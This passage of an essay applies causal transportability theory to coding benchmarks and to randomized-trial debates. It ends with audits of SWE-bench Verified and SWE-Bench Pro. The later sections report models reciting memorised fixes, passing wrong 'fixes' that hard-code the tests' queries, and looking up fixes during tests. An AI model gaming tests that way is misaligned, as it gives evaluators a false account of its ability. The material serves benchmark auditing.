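The new model's benchmark score is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 25 = 79%. In the workplace, the mix of tasks is different, and the score becomes 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 25 = 43%. The gain falls by more than half, even though the tests are sound and each model does as well on each kind of task as before. To make this correction, the firm only needs to sort a sample of its own tasks into clear and vague.

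The correction assumes that nothing else about the workplace affects success. A clear task at the firm must be as easy for each model as a clear task on the benchmark. That would be false if the firm's code relied on private libraries absent from both models' training data, or if the new model had memorized some of the benchmark's fixes. Each such difference adds an arrow from S to success, unless the firm can measure it and include it in Z. But as variables are added, the number of benchmark tasks for each combination of their values falls quickly. Three levels of clarity, four programming languages and three sizes of codebase make 36 combinations, so a 500-task benchmark would have about 14 tasks in each on average.

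Pearl and Bareinboim's later *Note on "Generalizability of Study Results"* (2019) cautions that a researcher who can judge other assumptions of comparability may not be able to judge this one, which involves the outcome, the treatment, the measured variables and the differences between populations all at once.

The firm also has to measure clarity directly. Suppose it used request length instead, and 95% of long requests were clear on the benchmark but only half were at the firm. The new model would succeed on 82% of long requests on the benchmark and 55% at the firm. Reweighting by length would give the wrong answer, as reweighting by language proficiency did.

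### Earlier uses in AI research

Some AI researchers already work with these ideas. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses selection diagrams to assess how well a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, would do in a new setting. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) deals more directly with benchmarks and jobs. Reynolds proposes checking each step of an argument from a benchmark score to a practical use, and thinks any step that involves a causal claim should meet the requirements of transportability theory.

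Other researchers use "transportability" more loosely. *Switching Contexts* (2021) defines the "transportability performance" of language software as its score in a new setting divided by its score in the original one, regardless of how the cases in the two settings differ. In the invented example, the old model's ratio is 32/56, or 0.57. A firm that applied this ratio to the new model's 79% would predict 45% instead of 43%. This error is small, but it would be larger if the two models' strengths differed more.

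*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves a limit on predicting AI systems that researchers have observed in only one setting. If such a system learns that some variables have shifted, but not how, researchers cannot predict its choices in any context, because they don't know what the system will take the change to be.

### Four ways the example can break

**The benchmark has no vague tasks.** The firm then knows that the new model gains 25 points on clear tasks, which contribute 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points to the workplace gain. It knows nothing about the gain on vague tasks, which make up the other 70% of its work, so the overall gain could be anywhere from −62.5 to +77.5 points, or from 7.5 to 77.5 if the firm assumes that the new model is no worse on vague tasks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, states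 that, in general, reweighting can work only if the source covers the kinds of case found in the target and the relation between cases and correct labels stays the same.

The firm needs new data to fill this gap, because no formula can. It could run a modest experiment with both models on a sample of vague tasks and combine the results with the benchmark's results on clear ones.

Having only a few vague tasks is nearly as bad. A 500-task benchmark in which 90% of the tasks are clear has only 50 vague ones. If the two models' results were independent, the 95% margin of error on the benchmark gain would be about plus or minus 5 points. After reweighting, the estimated workplace gain would be 11 points, plus or minus about 12. Running both models on the same tasks usually narrows these margins, but most of the uncertainty in the workplace estimate would still come from the 50 vague tasks.

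**Workplace reviewers apply different standards.** Suppose success means that a reviewer accepts the change, and the firm's reviewers are stricter than the benchmark's. S now points directly at success, and measuring more about the tasks won't block that path. The firm can fix this by having its own reviewers grade the benchmark patches from both models. The same standard then applies in both settings, and the firm can reweight the new acceptance rates as before.

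The firm could also use its own records. If nothing influences both which model a developer picks and whether the attempt succeeds, the firm can get the effect from the acceptance rates in those records and doesn't need the benchmark. Pearl and Bareinboim call this trivial transportability. But developers may save the hardest tasks for the new model. If the records don't include difficulty, it becomes a hidden cause of both the choice of model and the outcome. With the arrow from S to success, this gives the diagram for which Bareinboim and Pearl proved that no formula exists. The firm would then have to measure difficulty or assign the models at random.

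**Developers hand over different tasks once they have the new model.** People who find that a model is good at clear tasks may start trying it on vague ones. The second step in deriving the transport formula then fails, because the choice of model changes Z. Pearl and Bareinboim treat this kind of case in an example where the treatment changes a biological marker that in turn affects the disease. The remedy is to keep the weights as they would be under each treatment:

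P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z | do(x))

Suppose 30% of the tasks developers gave the old model were clear, but only 10% of the tasks they give the new model are. The new model's success rate is then 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 25% = 31%, slightly below the old model's 32%, although the new model is better at both kinds of task. The success rate also doesn't measure how much work gets done. If developers used to give the old model 30 clear and 70 vague tasks a month and now give the new one 30 clear and 270 vague tasks, the number of successes rises from 32 to 93.

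To make this repair, the firm needs to know which tasks developers give each model. It can learn this from its logs if the teams with the new model are otherwise like the teams without it. If enthusiasts with unusual work adopted the new model first, the firm should choose at random which teams get it. The benchmark rates must also apply within each class. If the extra vague tasks are much vaguer than the old ones, two classes are too few.

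**The benchmark's outcome is not the workplace's outcome.** Benchmarks usually record whether a patch passes tests, while a firm may care whether the change is still working a month later. Write T for the test result and Y for what the firm cares about:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σt P∗(y | do(x), t) P∗(t | do(x))

Reweighting gives the second factor, the workplace pass rates of 32% for the old model and 43% for the new one. The first factor is the chance that a patch is useful, given its test result and the model that wrote it. Suppose that no failing patch is useful, and that 75% of the old model's passing patches are useful but only 55% of the new model's are. Both models then produce a useful patch on about 24% of tasks, and the gain disappears.

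Reynolds shows how easily people miss this, using an example from legal research. Lawyers catch 90% of the defects in drafts from several AI systems, and the systems with better benchmark scores write drafts with fewer defects. That doesn't guarantee that their reviewed work will be better, because the weaker systems might mostly invent citations, which any reviewer catches, while the stronger ones mostly omit an important case, which nobody notices. The 90% average would then be far too high for the best systems. Reynolds's condition for using a single catch rate is that once we know whether a draft has a defect, knowing the benchmark score doesn't help us predict the final result.

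A link between tests and outcomes may not carry over to another setting, even if it is the same for both models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about language models used as graders, and it also applies to tests. Suppose a set of tests passes 95% of good patches and 20% of bad ones in every setting. In a setting where 80% of all patches are good, 95% of those that pass are good. In a setting where only 40% are good, that share falls to 76%, even though the tests pass good and bad patches at the same rates as before.

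To fix the example, the firm would have to track a sample of each model's patches in its own workplace and record both the test results and how each change turned out. That may make the benchmark unnecessary, since the firm could compare the final outcomes directly. The benchmark would still be useful for the next model, but only if the link between passing the tests and turning out well holds for that model too. Pearl and Bareinboim describe this risk in medicine, where drug makers rush to sell products that lower cholesterol once researchers accept it as a stand-in for heart disease. AI companies that train models to pass tests have a similar incentive.

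### Which measure of the effect stays constant

The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt objects to starting from outcomes in each group. In *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019), Huitfeldt imagines a trial in men which finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. Huitfeldt argues that, under Pearl and Bareinboim's approach, researchers could extend that finding to women only if they had measured every cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes. That seems far too demanding for a treatment that does nothing. Huitfeldt would instead carry over the size of the effect, meaning the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people, and adjust only for whatever changes that size.

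An effect's size can be measured in several ways, and the prediction for a new setting depends on which measure is assumed to stay the same. In Huitfeldt's example, 1% of Russians who don't play Russian roulette die within a year, compared with 18% of those who play once. In Norway, 0.5% die in an ordinary year. If everyone there played once, the predicted death rate would be 9% using Russia's ratio of death rates, 9.8% using its odds ratio, 17.5% using its difference in percentage points, and 17.1% using its ratio of survival rates. Huitfeldt trusts the last prediction because the survival ratio is about 5/6, the share of empty chambers in the revolver. Counting chambers is also much easier than measuring every cause of death that differs between Russia and Norway.

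Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, give conditions for this reasoning. If a treatment never prevents the outcome, and causes it in the same share of people who would otherwise not have had it, then the ratio of the proportions without the outcome (the survival ratio) is constant across populations. If the treatment never causes the outcome, and prevents it in the same share of people who would otherwise have had it, then the ratio of the proportions with the outcome (the risk ratio) is constant. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, connect these conditions to biology. For example, if a drug triggers an allergic reaction only in people with some predisposing factor, the survival ratio is constant when that factor is equally common in both populations and unrelated to the other causes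 of such reactions.

Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reply that selection diagrams can represent this knowledge. In their version of the roulette trial, 17.5% of players and 1% of non-players die in Los Angeles, while New York's ordinary death rate is 5%. A simple diagram with an arrow from S to death gives no prediction, so they split the causes of death into poor health, which differs between the cities, and bad luck with the revolver, which doesn't. They assume that the two are independent and that either is enough to kill. The game therefore kills (17.5 − 1)/99, or one in six, of those who would otherwise have survived. The predicted death rate in New York is 5% plus a sixth of the other 95%, or 20.8%.

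Cinelli, introducing the reply online, says that the standard diagram gives no answer because the result depends on how the causes combine to produce the outcome, which the diagram leaves out. Pearl and Bareinboim had themselves noted in 2014 that their conditions were a worst case, and that further assumptions about how causes combine could allow more results to carry over. So Huitfeldt is right that the simple diagrams often give no answer where a sensible person would give one. But holding an effect measure constant is also an assumption about mechanisms, and the refined diagram makes it easier to see when that assumption fails.

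Cinelli and Pearl test the idea on three trials of vitamin A for children, two in Indonesia and one in Nepal. The counts they report show how misleading percentage points can be:

| Trial | Deaths without vitamin A | Deaths with vitamin A | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aceh | 1.06% | 0.78% | 0.3 points | 0.73 |
| West Java | 4.59% | 3.22% | 1.4 points | 0.70 |
| Sarlahi | 1.48% | 1.05% | 0.4 points | 0.71 |

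The difference was nearly five times as large in West Java as in Aceh, but the ratio hardly changed. Cinelli and Pearl predicted the survival rate of treated children in West Java from the Aceh trial and West Java's death rate without the vitamin, assuming that vitamin A never causes a death. They predicted 96.7%, and the actual rate was 96.8%. They warn against applying the method where many children die of causes that vitamin A cannot affect, because the ratio may not stay constant there.

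The same choice arises for a benchmark gain. In the invented example, suppose the firm knows that the old model succeeds on 32% of its tasks but hasn't sorted them into clear and vague. Its prediction for the new model depends on what it holds constant between the benchmark and the workplace:

| Measure held constant | Value on the benchmark | Predicted success in the workplace | Predicted gain |
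|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 23 points | 55% | 23 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.41 | 45% | 13 points |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.48 | 68% | 36 points |
| Odds ratio | 2.96 | 58% | 26 points |

The right answer in the example is 43%, a gain of 11 points, so all four predictions are too high. Carrying over percentage points can also give impossible results. At a firm where the old model succeeded on 80% of tasks, adding 23 points would give 103%.

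Each ratio stays constant under a different mechanism. If the new model can do everything the old one could and also solves a fixed share of the tasks the old one failed, the ratio of failure rates stays constant. The gain in percentage points is then larger in a workplace where the old model fails more often than it did on the benchmark. If instead a task is solvable only when the request contains some essential detail, and each model succeeds on a fixed share of the requests that contain it, the ratio of success rates stays constant. The gain in percentage points then shrinks as fewer requests contain the detail. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls such a detail a support factor, a condition that must be present for a cause to produce its effect.

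Such assumptions are easier to check for software than for medicine, because two models can attempt the same task, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and go without it. Researchers can therefore use a benchmark to measure directly what share of the old model's failures the new one fixes and what share of its successes the new one loses, although they need repeated runs to separate real differences from luck.

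Cinelli and Pearl also show that results from two settings can rule out an assumption. With the invented figures, their method rules out the assumption that the new model fixes the same share of the old model's failures, and loses the same share of its successes, on clear and vague tasks, because the share it fixes would have to be −5%. The figures fit the reverse assumption, that the old model can do 70% of the tasks the new one solves and about 3% of those the new one fails, whether the tasks are clear or vague. This is why the ratio of success rates came closest to the right answer.

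## What the dispute over randomized trials adds

To predict how a new model will do in a workplace, a firm needs to know which conditions the model's success depends on, such as whether requests contain the necessary details. Economists and philosophers have long argued about where such knowledge comes from, mostly in disputes over randomized trials of social programmes. A sound trial shows that a programme worked in one place, but a government elsewhere wants to know whether it will work in its own schools or villages.

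Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley separated these questions in 1963. A study has internal validity if the treatment caused the difference the researchers observed, and external validity to the extent that the result holds elsewhere. Randomization helps with internal validity, but it doesn't make the participants typical, since they had to agree to take part. Hunt Allcott's study of site selection suggests that the places that host trials can be unusual too.

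### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie wrote *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) for people who have to decide whether to adopt a policy that succeeded elsewhere. In their account, such a decision needs an argument with three premises:

1. The policy worked there.
2. It can play the same causal role here.
3. The support factors it needs are present here.

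If all three are true, the policy will work here, at least for some people. A trial provides evidence only that the policy worked there. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, explain why the rest needs evidence of its own. A television left on can burn down a house, but only if the wiring is faulty and something nearby can catch fire. Most causes depend on support factors like these, which Deaton and Cartwright represent as

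*Y*ᵢ = θ(*w*ᵢ)*T*ᵢ + Σⱼ γⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ

Here *Y*ᵢ is the outcome for person *i*, and *T*ᵢ is 1 if that person gets the treatment and 0 otherwise. The *x* terms are other causes of the outcome, and each γ is the strength of one of them. The person's support factors are *w*ᵢ, and θ(*w*ᵢ) is the effect of the treatment on someone with those factors. A trial estimates the average of θ(*w*ᵢ) among its participants. That average can differ in a population with different support factors, and Deaton and Cartwright think support factors are the kind of thing that varies from place to place.

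Many governments pay poor parents to send their children to school. Deaton and Cartwright think this often works because most parents want the money and don't object to education, and there are usually schools nearby. But they cite 29 estimates of the effect on attendance that range from −8 to +38 percentage points, with all but four positive. A government could reasonably expect the payments to help, but it couldn't say how much, or whether another policy would be better value.

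The requirement that the policy can play the same causal role is harder to check, because it concerns how things work in the new place. Pressing a toaster's lever toasts bread, but no support factor will make a car's accelerator, which is also a lever, toast bread. Reweighting a trial's results, as in the transport formula, corrects for support factors that are more or less common in the new place, but it assumes that the same equation holds in both places.

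Repeating the trial may not help either. Deaton and Cartwright use Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns over many mornings to expect food from the farmer, who then wrings its neck on Christmas morning. More such mornings would not have warned the chicken, because it didn't know why the farmer was feeding it.

### Feeding children in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

Cartwright often cites the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project, which the World Bank began in 1995. According to *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012), the Bank based its design on a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and made little effort to adapt it. Village women weighed infants regularly. If a child was malnourished or growing too slowly, the mother got advice and the child got extra food. The planners expected most of the benefit to come from the advice, because they blamed malnutrition on ignorance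 more than on poverty.

Malnutrition fell in the project areas, and the Bank decided to expand the programme before anyone had evaluated it. But malnutrition was falling across the country as rice yields and incomes rose. *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* (White, 2009) describes an evaluation that compared children in the project areas with similar children elsewhere and found no significant effect overall, although the most malnourished children did benefit.

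White goes through the steps between the project and a better-fed child to find where the project failed. About 90% of eligible women brought their children, so attendance wasn't the problem. Mothers learned what the project taught, but many didn't act on it. Some were too poor, some lived with a mother-in-law who ran the household and preferred the traditional way, and men did the shopping. Some of the extra food went to other people or replaced a meal the child would have had anyway. When the evaluators showed sample growth charts to the women who did the weighing, most couldn't tell which children belonged in the programme.

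Cartwright and Hardie conclude that planners have to describe a policy at the right level. "Advise the mother" and "advise whoever decides what the child eats" may be the same policy in one place but not in another. The evaluators likewise recommended including husbands and mothers-in-law.

Nobody had firmly established that the policy worked in Tamil Nadu, which weakens the example. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, called it one of very few programmes in the world to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale and over a long period, but White says no study of it was rigorous by the standards of 2009. The failure in Bangladesh may therefore partly reflect an overestimate of the original success, as well as missing support factors.

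### Imbens and Pearl reply

In *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2009), the econometrician Guido Imbens defends experiments against an earlier paper by Deaton and one by James Heckman and Sergio Urzua. Imbens accepts that experiments can't answer many important questions, such as what a merger or a macroeconomic policy will do. But he thinks no other design is as credible where an experiment is feasible, and he would rather have a believable estimate for part of a population than a doubtful one for all of it.

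Imbens imagines that California is considering smaller classes and can draw on a randomized experiment in Tennessee and studies from Israel and Connecticut. The Tennessee study gives the best evidence that class size was the cause. The Connecticut study is the most relevant in timing, population and outcomes. None of them answers California's question, but Imbens would use each to adjust the state's estimate and would trust the combination more than any single study. In *Comments On* (2018), a response to Deaton and Cartwright, Imbens worries that their criticism could make economists less careful about establishing causes.

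Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, answer that external validity depends on facts about the place where a result will be applied, so it isn't a property of the study. They also ask in what ways two populations have to be similar, which is a problem for Imbens's example. Giving the Connecticut study more weight because Connecticut resembles California makes sense only if the two states are alike in ways that affect how class size works, and none of the three studies can establish that by itself. Imbens is right, though, that no amount of knowledge about California would correct a study that had attributed the effect of richer parents to smaller classes.

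In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Pearl (2018) agrees with Deaton and Cartwright that trials deserve no special status. But he complains that Deaton and Cartwright call for a way to combine trials with other knowledge when the theory behind selection diagrams already provides one. He points out that where this theory yields no answer, no other method can get one without adding assumptions.

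Deaton and Cartwright had objected that this theory requires researchers to know the whole causal structure, which trials let them avoid. Pearl replies that the knowledge it requires is different and more manageable. In the example of Los Angeles and New York, researchers don't need to know why some people seek the treatment and others don't, because the trial assigns it at random. They do need to know how the two populations differ, which they can partly control because they recruit the participants.

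Deaton and Cartwright respond that researchers also need to know where the populations do not differ, since each missing arrow in a selection diagram represents an assumption that they are the same in that respect. Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems show which assumptions are needed, but Deaton and Cartwright ask what would justify those assumptions.

Pearl has the stronger argument about method. Researchers often need to know much less than the whole causal structure, and a diagram shows them which parts they need. But applying his theory requires the knowledge that Cartwright says is missing. To draw a selection diagram, the Bank's planners would have had to decide whether the two places differed in who controls a child's food, and they could only have found that out by asking people in Bangladesh.

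### The extrapolator's circle

Checking whether a study's result applies in a new place can be self-defeating, because researchers who learn enough about the new place to trust the study may no longer need it. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple case. A study finds that X affects Y by changing Z. To check that the same mechanism exists in the new place, researchers confirm that X changes Z there and that Z changes Y there. They have then shown that X affects Y in the new place without relying on the original study's result.

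Adjusting for measured differences doesn't avoid the circle. Khosrowi supposes that extra lessons increase the benefit of schooling in one place, because pupils use them to review classwork. In another place, classmates look down on pupils who need extra lessons, and those pupils lose confidence and do worse. Researchers who only counted how many pupils took extra lessons would adjust their prediction for the other place in the wrong direction. They could run an experiment there to find out how the lessons work, but the same experiment would measure the effect of schooling that they were trying to predict.

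Steel's solution is to compare only the stages at which the two places are likely to differ, preferably late ones that every earlier effect has to pass through. Trott recounts Steel's main example in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and researchers can't ethically feed them to people. Researchers found that mice break the poison down very effectively at a late stage of metabolism, whereas rats and humans do not. Rats were therefore the better guide to the effect on humans, and nobody had to trace the whole process in humans.

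Khosrowi doubts that this helps policymakers much. People had already been eating aflatoxins and some had liver cancer, so researchers were explaining something that had happened. A government usually wants to predict the effect of a policy that nobody in its population has experienced, so the process it wants to examine hasn't started.

A firm considering an AI coding tool is in an easier position than either. It can often learn about its own workplace directly by giving the tool to a few teams for a month, in which case it needs benchmarks only to decide which tool to try. The circle is a more serious problem for claims that AI can replace engineers, because a direct test means running the firm without them, and the damage might take a year to appear.

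Steel's advice about late stages is still useful. At a firm where a person reviews every change before it goes into the product, faster coding gets more work finished only if the reviewers can keep up. If they are already two weeks behind, the firm can see from its own records that faster coding alone won't help much. Khosrowi's doubt applies here too, because the firm can't tell from records made before the tool arrived how long reviewers will take to check code the tool wrote.

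### One kind of contract, two employers

Sometimes a programme's results depend on who runs it. Trials in western Kenya and India had found that pupils' test scores rose when schools got an extra teacher on a short-term contract. *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2012) describes a new trial that extended the idea to all eight Kenyan provinces and compared two organisations running it, an international charity and the Ministry of Education. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* gives the sample as 192 government primary schools and lists World Vision Kenya among the partners. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) notes that the trial was part of a real national reform of teacher hiring.

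Test scores rose across very different parts of the country when the charity ran the programme, but the effect was zero when the government ran it. An earlier version of the study, *Scaling Up What Works*, attributes the difference to problems in carrying out the programme and to political forces that its expansion set off.

A researcher who had adjusted the older results for differences between pupils and regions would have predicted success under the ministry too. The trial revealed the problem because it varied the organisation in charge. Deaton and Cartwright similarly report that, in a larger collection of development trials, programmes run by governments usually had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities.

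The same thing could happen with AI tools. In a pilot, the vendor's engineers might configure the tool and answer questions the same day, while in the full rollout an overworked IT department handles setup and support. A firm could test for this by having the vendor set up the tool for some randomly chosen teams and its own staff set it up for others.

### How a benchmark run differs from a workplace

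In 2023, Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman published a framework that sorts differences between a study and its target into differences in units (the people or things studied), treatments, outcomes and contexts. A benchmark run differs from a workplace in all four. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) traces these categories to an earlier textbook by Campbell and two colleagues.

| Kind of difference | Benchmark run | Workplace |
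|---|---|---|
| Units | Tasks from public projects, each with a known solution | The firm's own tasks, and the people who work on them |
| Treatments | One model with one scaffold, often given a single attempt | A tool that people can use, correct or ignore |
| Outcomes | Whether hidden tests pass | Finished work, its cost, and the faults that appear later |
| Contexts | A separate copy of the code, ready to run | Shared code that colleagues are changing, with deadlines, access rules and a queue for review |

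The effect of a treatment also depends on what people would have had without it. Deaton and Cartwright describe a programme that gave very poor families livestock, training and other support. One study found mostly positive effects in five of six countries, but a separate trial in South India did not, because families in the comparison group were getting much the same benefits elsewhere. Likewise, a firm whose developers already use last year's model should expect a smaller gain from a new one than a firm whose developers have never used AI.

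The number of people who get the treatment can change the context. Fertilizer may raise the income of a few farmers in a trial, but if every farmer uses it, the larger harvest can lower the crop's price so far that they all earn less. Similarly, one team with an AI tool can send its extra changes to reviewers on other teams, but if every team has the tool, the extra changes may pile up waiting for review.

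Egami and Hartman separate predicting the size of an effect from predicting only its direction. A firm deciding whether to buy a cheap tool may need to know only whether to expect some benefit. A firm that plans to cut a fifth of its engineers needs to know the size, and small differences of any of the four kinds could make its estimate wrong.

### Support factors for coding AI

For a coding tool, support factors include a clear request, good tests and a competent reviewer. Without a clear request, the model may solve the wrong problem, and the developer may not notice until the work is done. Good tests let the model and the developer find mistakes quickly. The reviewer needs to know the code well enough to spot a bad change that passes the tests, and needs time to look.

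Suppose a tool saves 30 minutes on a task when all three are present and wastes 10 minutes otherwise. At a firm where 80% of tasks have all three, it saves an average of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 minutes per task. At a firm where 30% do, it saves an average of 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 10 = 2 minutes. A careful trial at either firm would correctly measure the saving there but poorly predict the saving at the other.

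To estimate its average saving, a firm would have to take a sample of tasks and check whether each one has a clear request, good tests and a competent reviewer. Counting each factor separately wouldn't show how often all three occur together. If each is present in 80% of tasks, the share with all three could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and the average saving could be anywhere from 6 to 22 minutes.

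A benchmark mostly supplies these conditions. Developers screened SWE-bench Verified for clear issues, every project in it has tests, and hidden tests replace the reviewer. A gain on such tasks therefore shows little about what happens when one of the conditions is missing. To find out, researchers could run the same models on the same tasks after removing details from the request or deleting the project's own tests.

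### Where the comparison with trials fails

The dispute over randomized trials starts from a programme that worked somewhere. A benchmark run is a good experiment on which of two models passes more tasks, but no developers take part, so it can't compare what they finish with the tool to what they finish without it. It therefore provides no estimate of an effect on work that might carry over to another firm, however similar the firm's tasks are to the benchmark's. Researchers can estimate that effect by giving AI to some developers at random and withholding it from others. Cartwright's questions about support factors apply only once researchers have that estimate.

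A benchmark is more like the test in Bangladesh, where evaluators showed growth charts to the women who weighed the infants. The programme depended on the women reading the charts correctly, so their poor results helped explain why it failed. If they had all read the charts perfectly, the right children would have entered the programme, but some of the children's food would still have gone to other people.

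## Audits of coding benchmarks

A benchmark gain is informative only if the underlying tasks and tests are sound. Auditors check this one task at a time. They read the description, the hidden tests and the reference fix (the change the project's developers merged), then judge whether a correct solution would pass and a wrong one would fail. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the most widely used coding benchmarks and withdrew its support for both.

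### SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI reviewed the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

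The audit found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, only solutions written in one particular way could pass the tests. For example, a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that import a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description left out. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

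The 59.4% applies only to the tasks the auditors picked. They chose tasks that o3, a strong model, had trouble with, and unfair tasks are bound to be common among those. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be defective. But this selection would miss many tasks whose tests accept wrong answers, because o3 would probably have passed those every time.

OpenAI considered the defective tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or engineer. Yet Claude Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%, which means it failed only about 22 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 59 of the 82 defective ones, either by guessing what the tests required or through prior exposure to it.

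OpenAI had found signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. To look for contamination more widely, its researchers used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. They gave GPT-5 the reference fix and 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. In the most serious cases, they used a separate model to check that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word.

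These recitations are strong evidence that the models' training data included some of the tasks, but they don't show how many passes depended on that exposure. OpenAI also reported evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had been trained on, because they had learned details that the task descriptions left out. It concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, stopped reporting the score, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

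Some failures come from the test setup rather than the model or the wording of the task. In the Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026), researchers submitted the reference fixes, which should always pass. On SWE-bench Verified, 90.8% passed in the team's first setup and about 98.6% in a clean one. On FeatBench, a benchmark of new features, only 37% passed at first. After the team partly repaired the software that runs the tests, GPT-5's score rose from 21.8% to 41.0%, though the model hadn't changed.

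### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a harder benchmark that the company described as contamination-resistant. The day after OpenAI recommended it, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The author used Claude to analyse them and often found tests that barely checked the required feature. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. In another, the tests treat "is not one of" as "is one of", so a correct solution fails.

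OpenAI published its own audit on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, running tests and checking whether the surrounding code cleared up any ambiguity, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

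Most of the broken tasks had one of four defects, which the table illustrates with tasks from both benchmarks. The OpenLibrary example comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

| Defect | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Pylint: the tests require a function name that the description never gives | Lowers it, because correct solutions fail |
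| Underspecified description | SymPy: the description covers one bug, the tests cover three | Lowers it, because models can't know what else to do |
| Misleading description | OpenLibrary: the description asks for one space, the tests expect two | Lowers it, because models that follow the instructions fail |
| Low-coverage tests | NodeBB: the tests never try to register without an email address | Raises it, because incomplete solutions pass |

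The three defects that lower scores can still exaggerate the improvement from one model to another. If a newer model has memorized the fixes and an older one hasn't, the newer model will pass unfair tasks that the older one fails.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

Some of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro can still be passed. If they were all impossible, no model could score more than about 70%, but the best score was 80.3% (587 of 731 tasks).

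Low-coverage tests explain part of the excess. The agents found them in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged them the main problem in about 69 (9.4%). Excluding those tasks leaves 170 broken tasks on the agents' count and 180 on the engineers', with defects that tend to make correct solutions fail. A model that failed all of these and passed every other task would score 76.7% on the agents' count or 75.4% on the engineers'. The best model passed 26 more tasks than that on the agents' count and 36 more on the engineers'.

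Those figures are minimums because they assume the model passed every sound task. If it passed only 90% of the sound tasks and all of the ones with low-coverage tests, it would have had to pass nearly half of the unfair tasks: 79 of 170 by the agents' count, or 84 of 180 by the engineers'.

The model could have passed some of the flawed tasks by guessing correctly. Overly strict tests reject many correct solutions but not all of them, and a model may pick the required function name because the project names its other functions that way. An engineer who did the same would deserve credit. A model is less likely to guess that a test requires two spaces when the instructions ask for one, so exposure to the answer is a more likely explanation in such cases. The share of tasks with each defect doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers, so it can't distinguish guessing from exposure.

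VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes another audit, by Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and had a language model judge patches from ten model configurations. The benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of the patches that the language model judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong. If the tests rejected 24% of all correct patches, a model that solved every task would score 76%.

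Low-coverage tests may be more common than OpenAI's percentages suggest. Its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which probably made it better at finding tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a repaired version, for which experts audited every task. Even so, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found wrong fixes that pass the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of these fixes was supposed to rewrite search queries but only contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The finding doesn't show how often models submit such fixes when they are trying to solve the task.

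### Models that look up the fix

A model can solve a benchmark task by finding the fix during the test, even if it didn't memorize the fix in training. The bugs in these benchmarks come from public projects that fixed them long ago, so the fix is usually on the web, and sometimes in the copy of the project's history that comes with the task.

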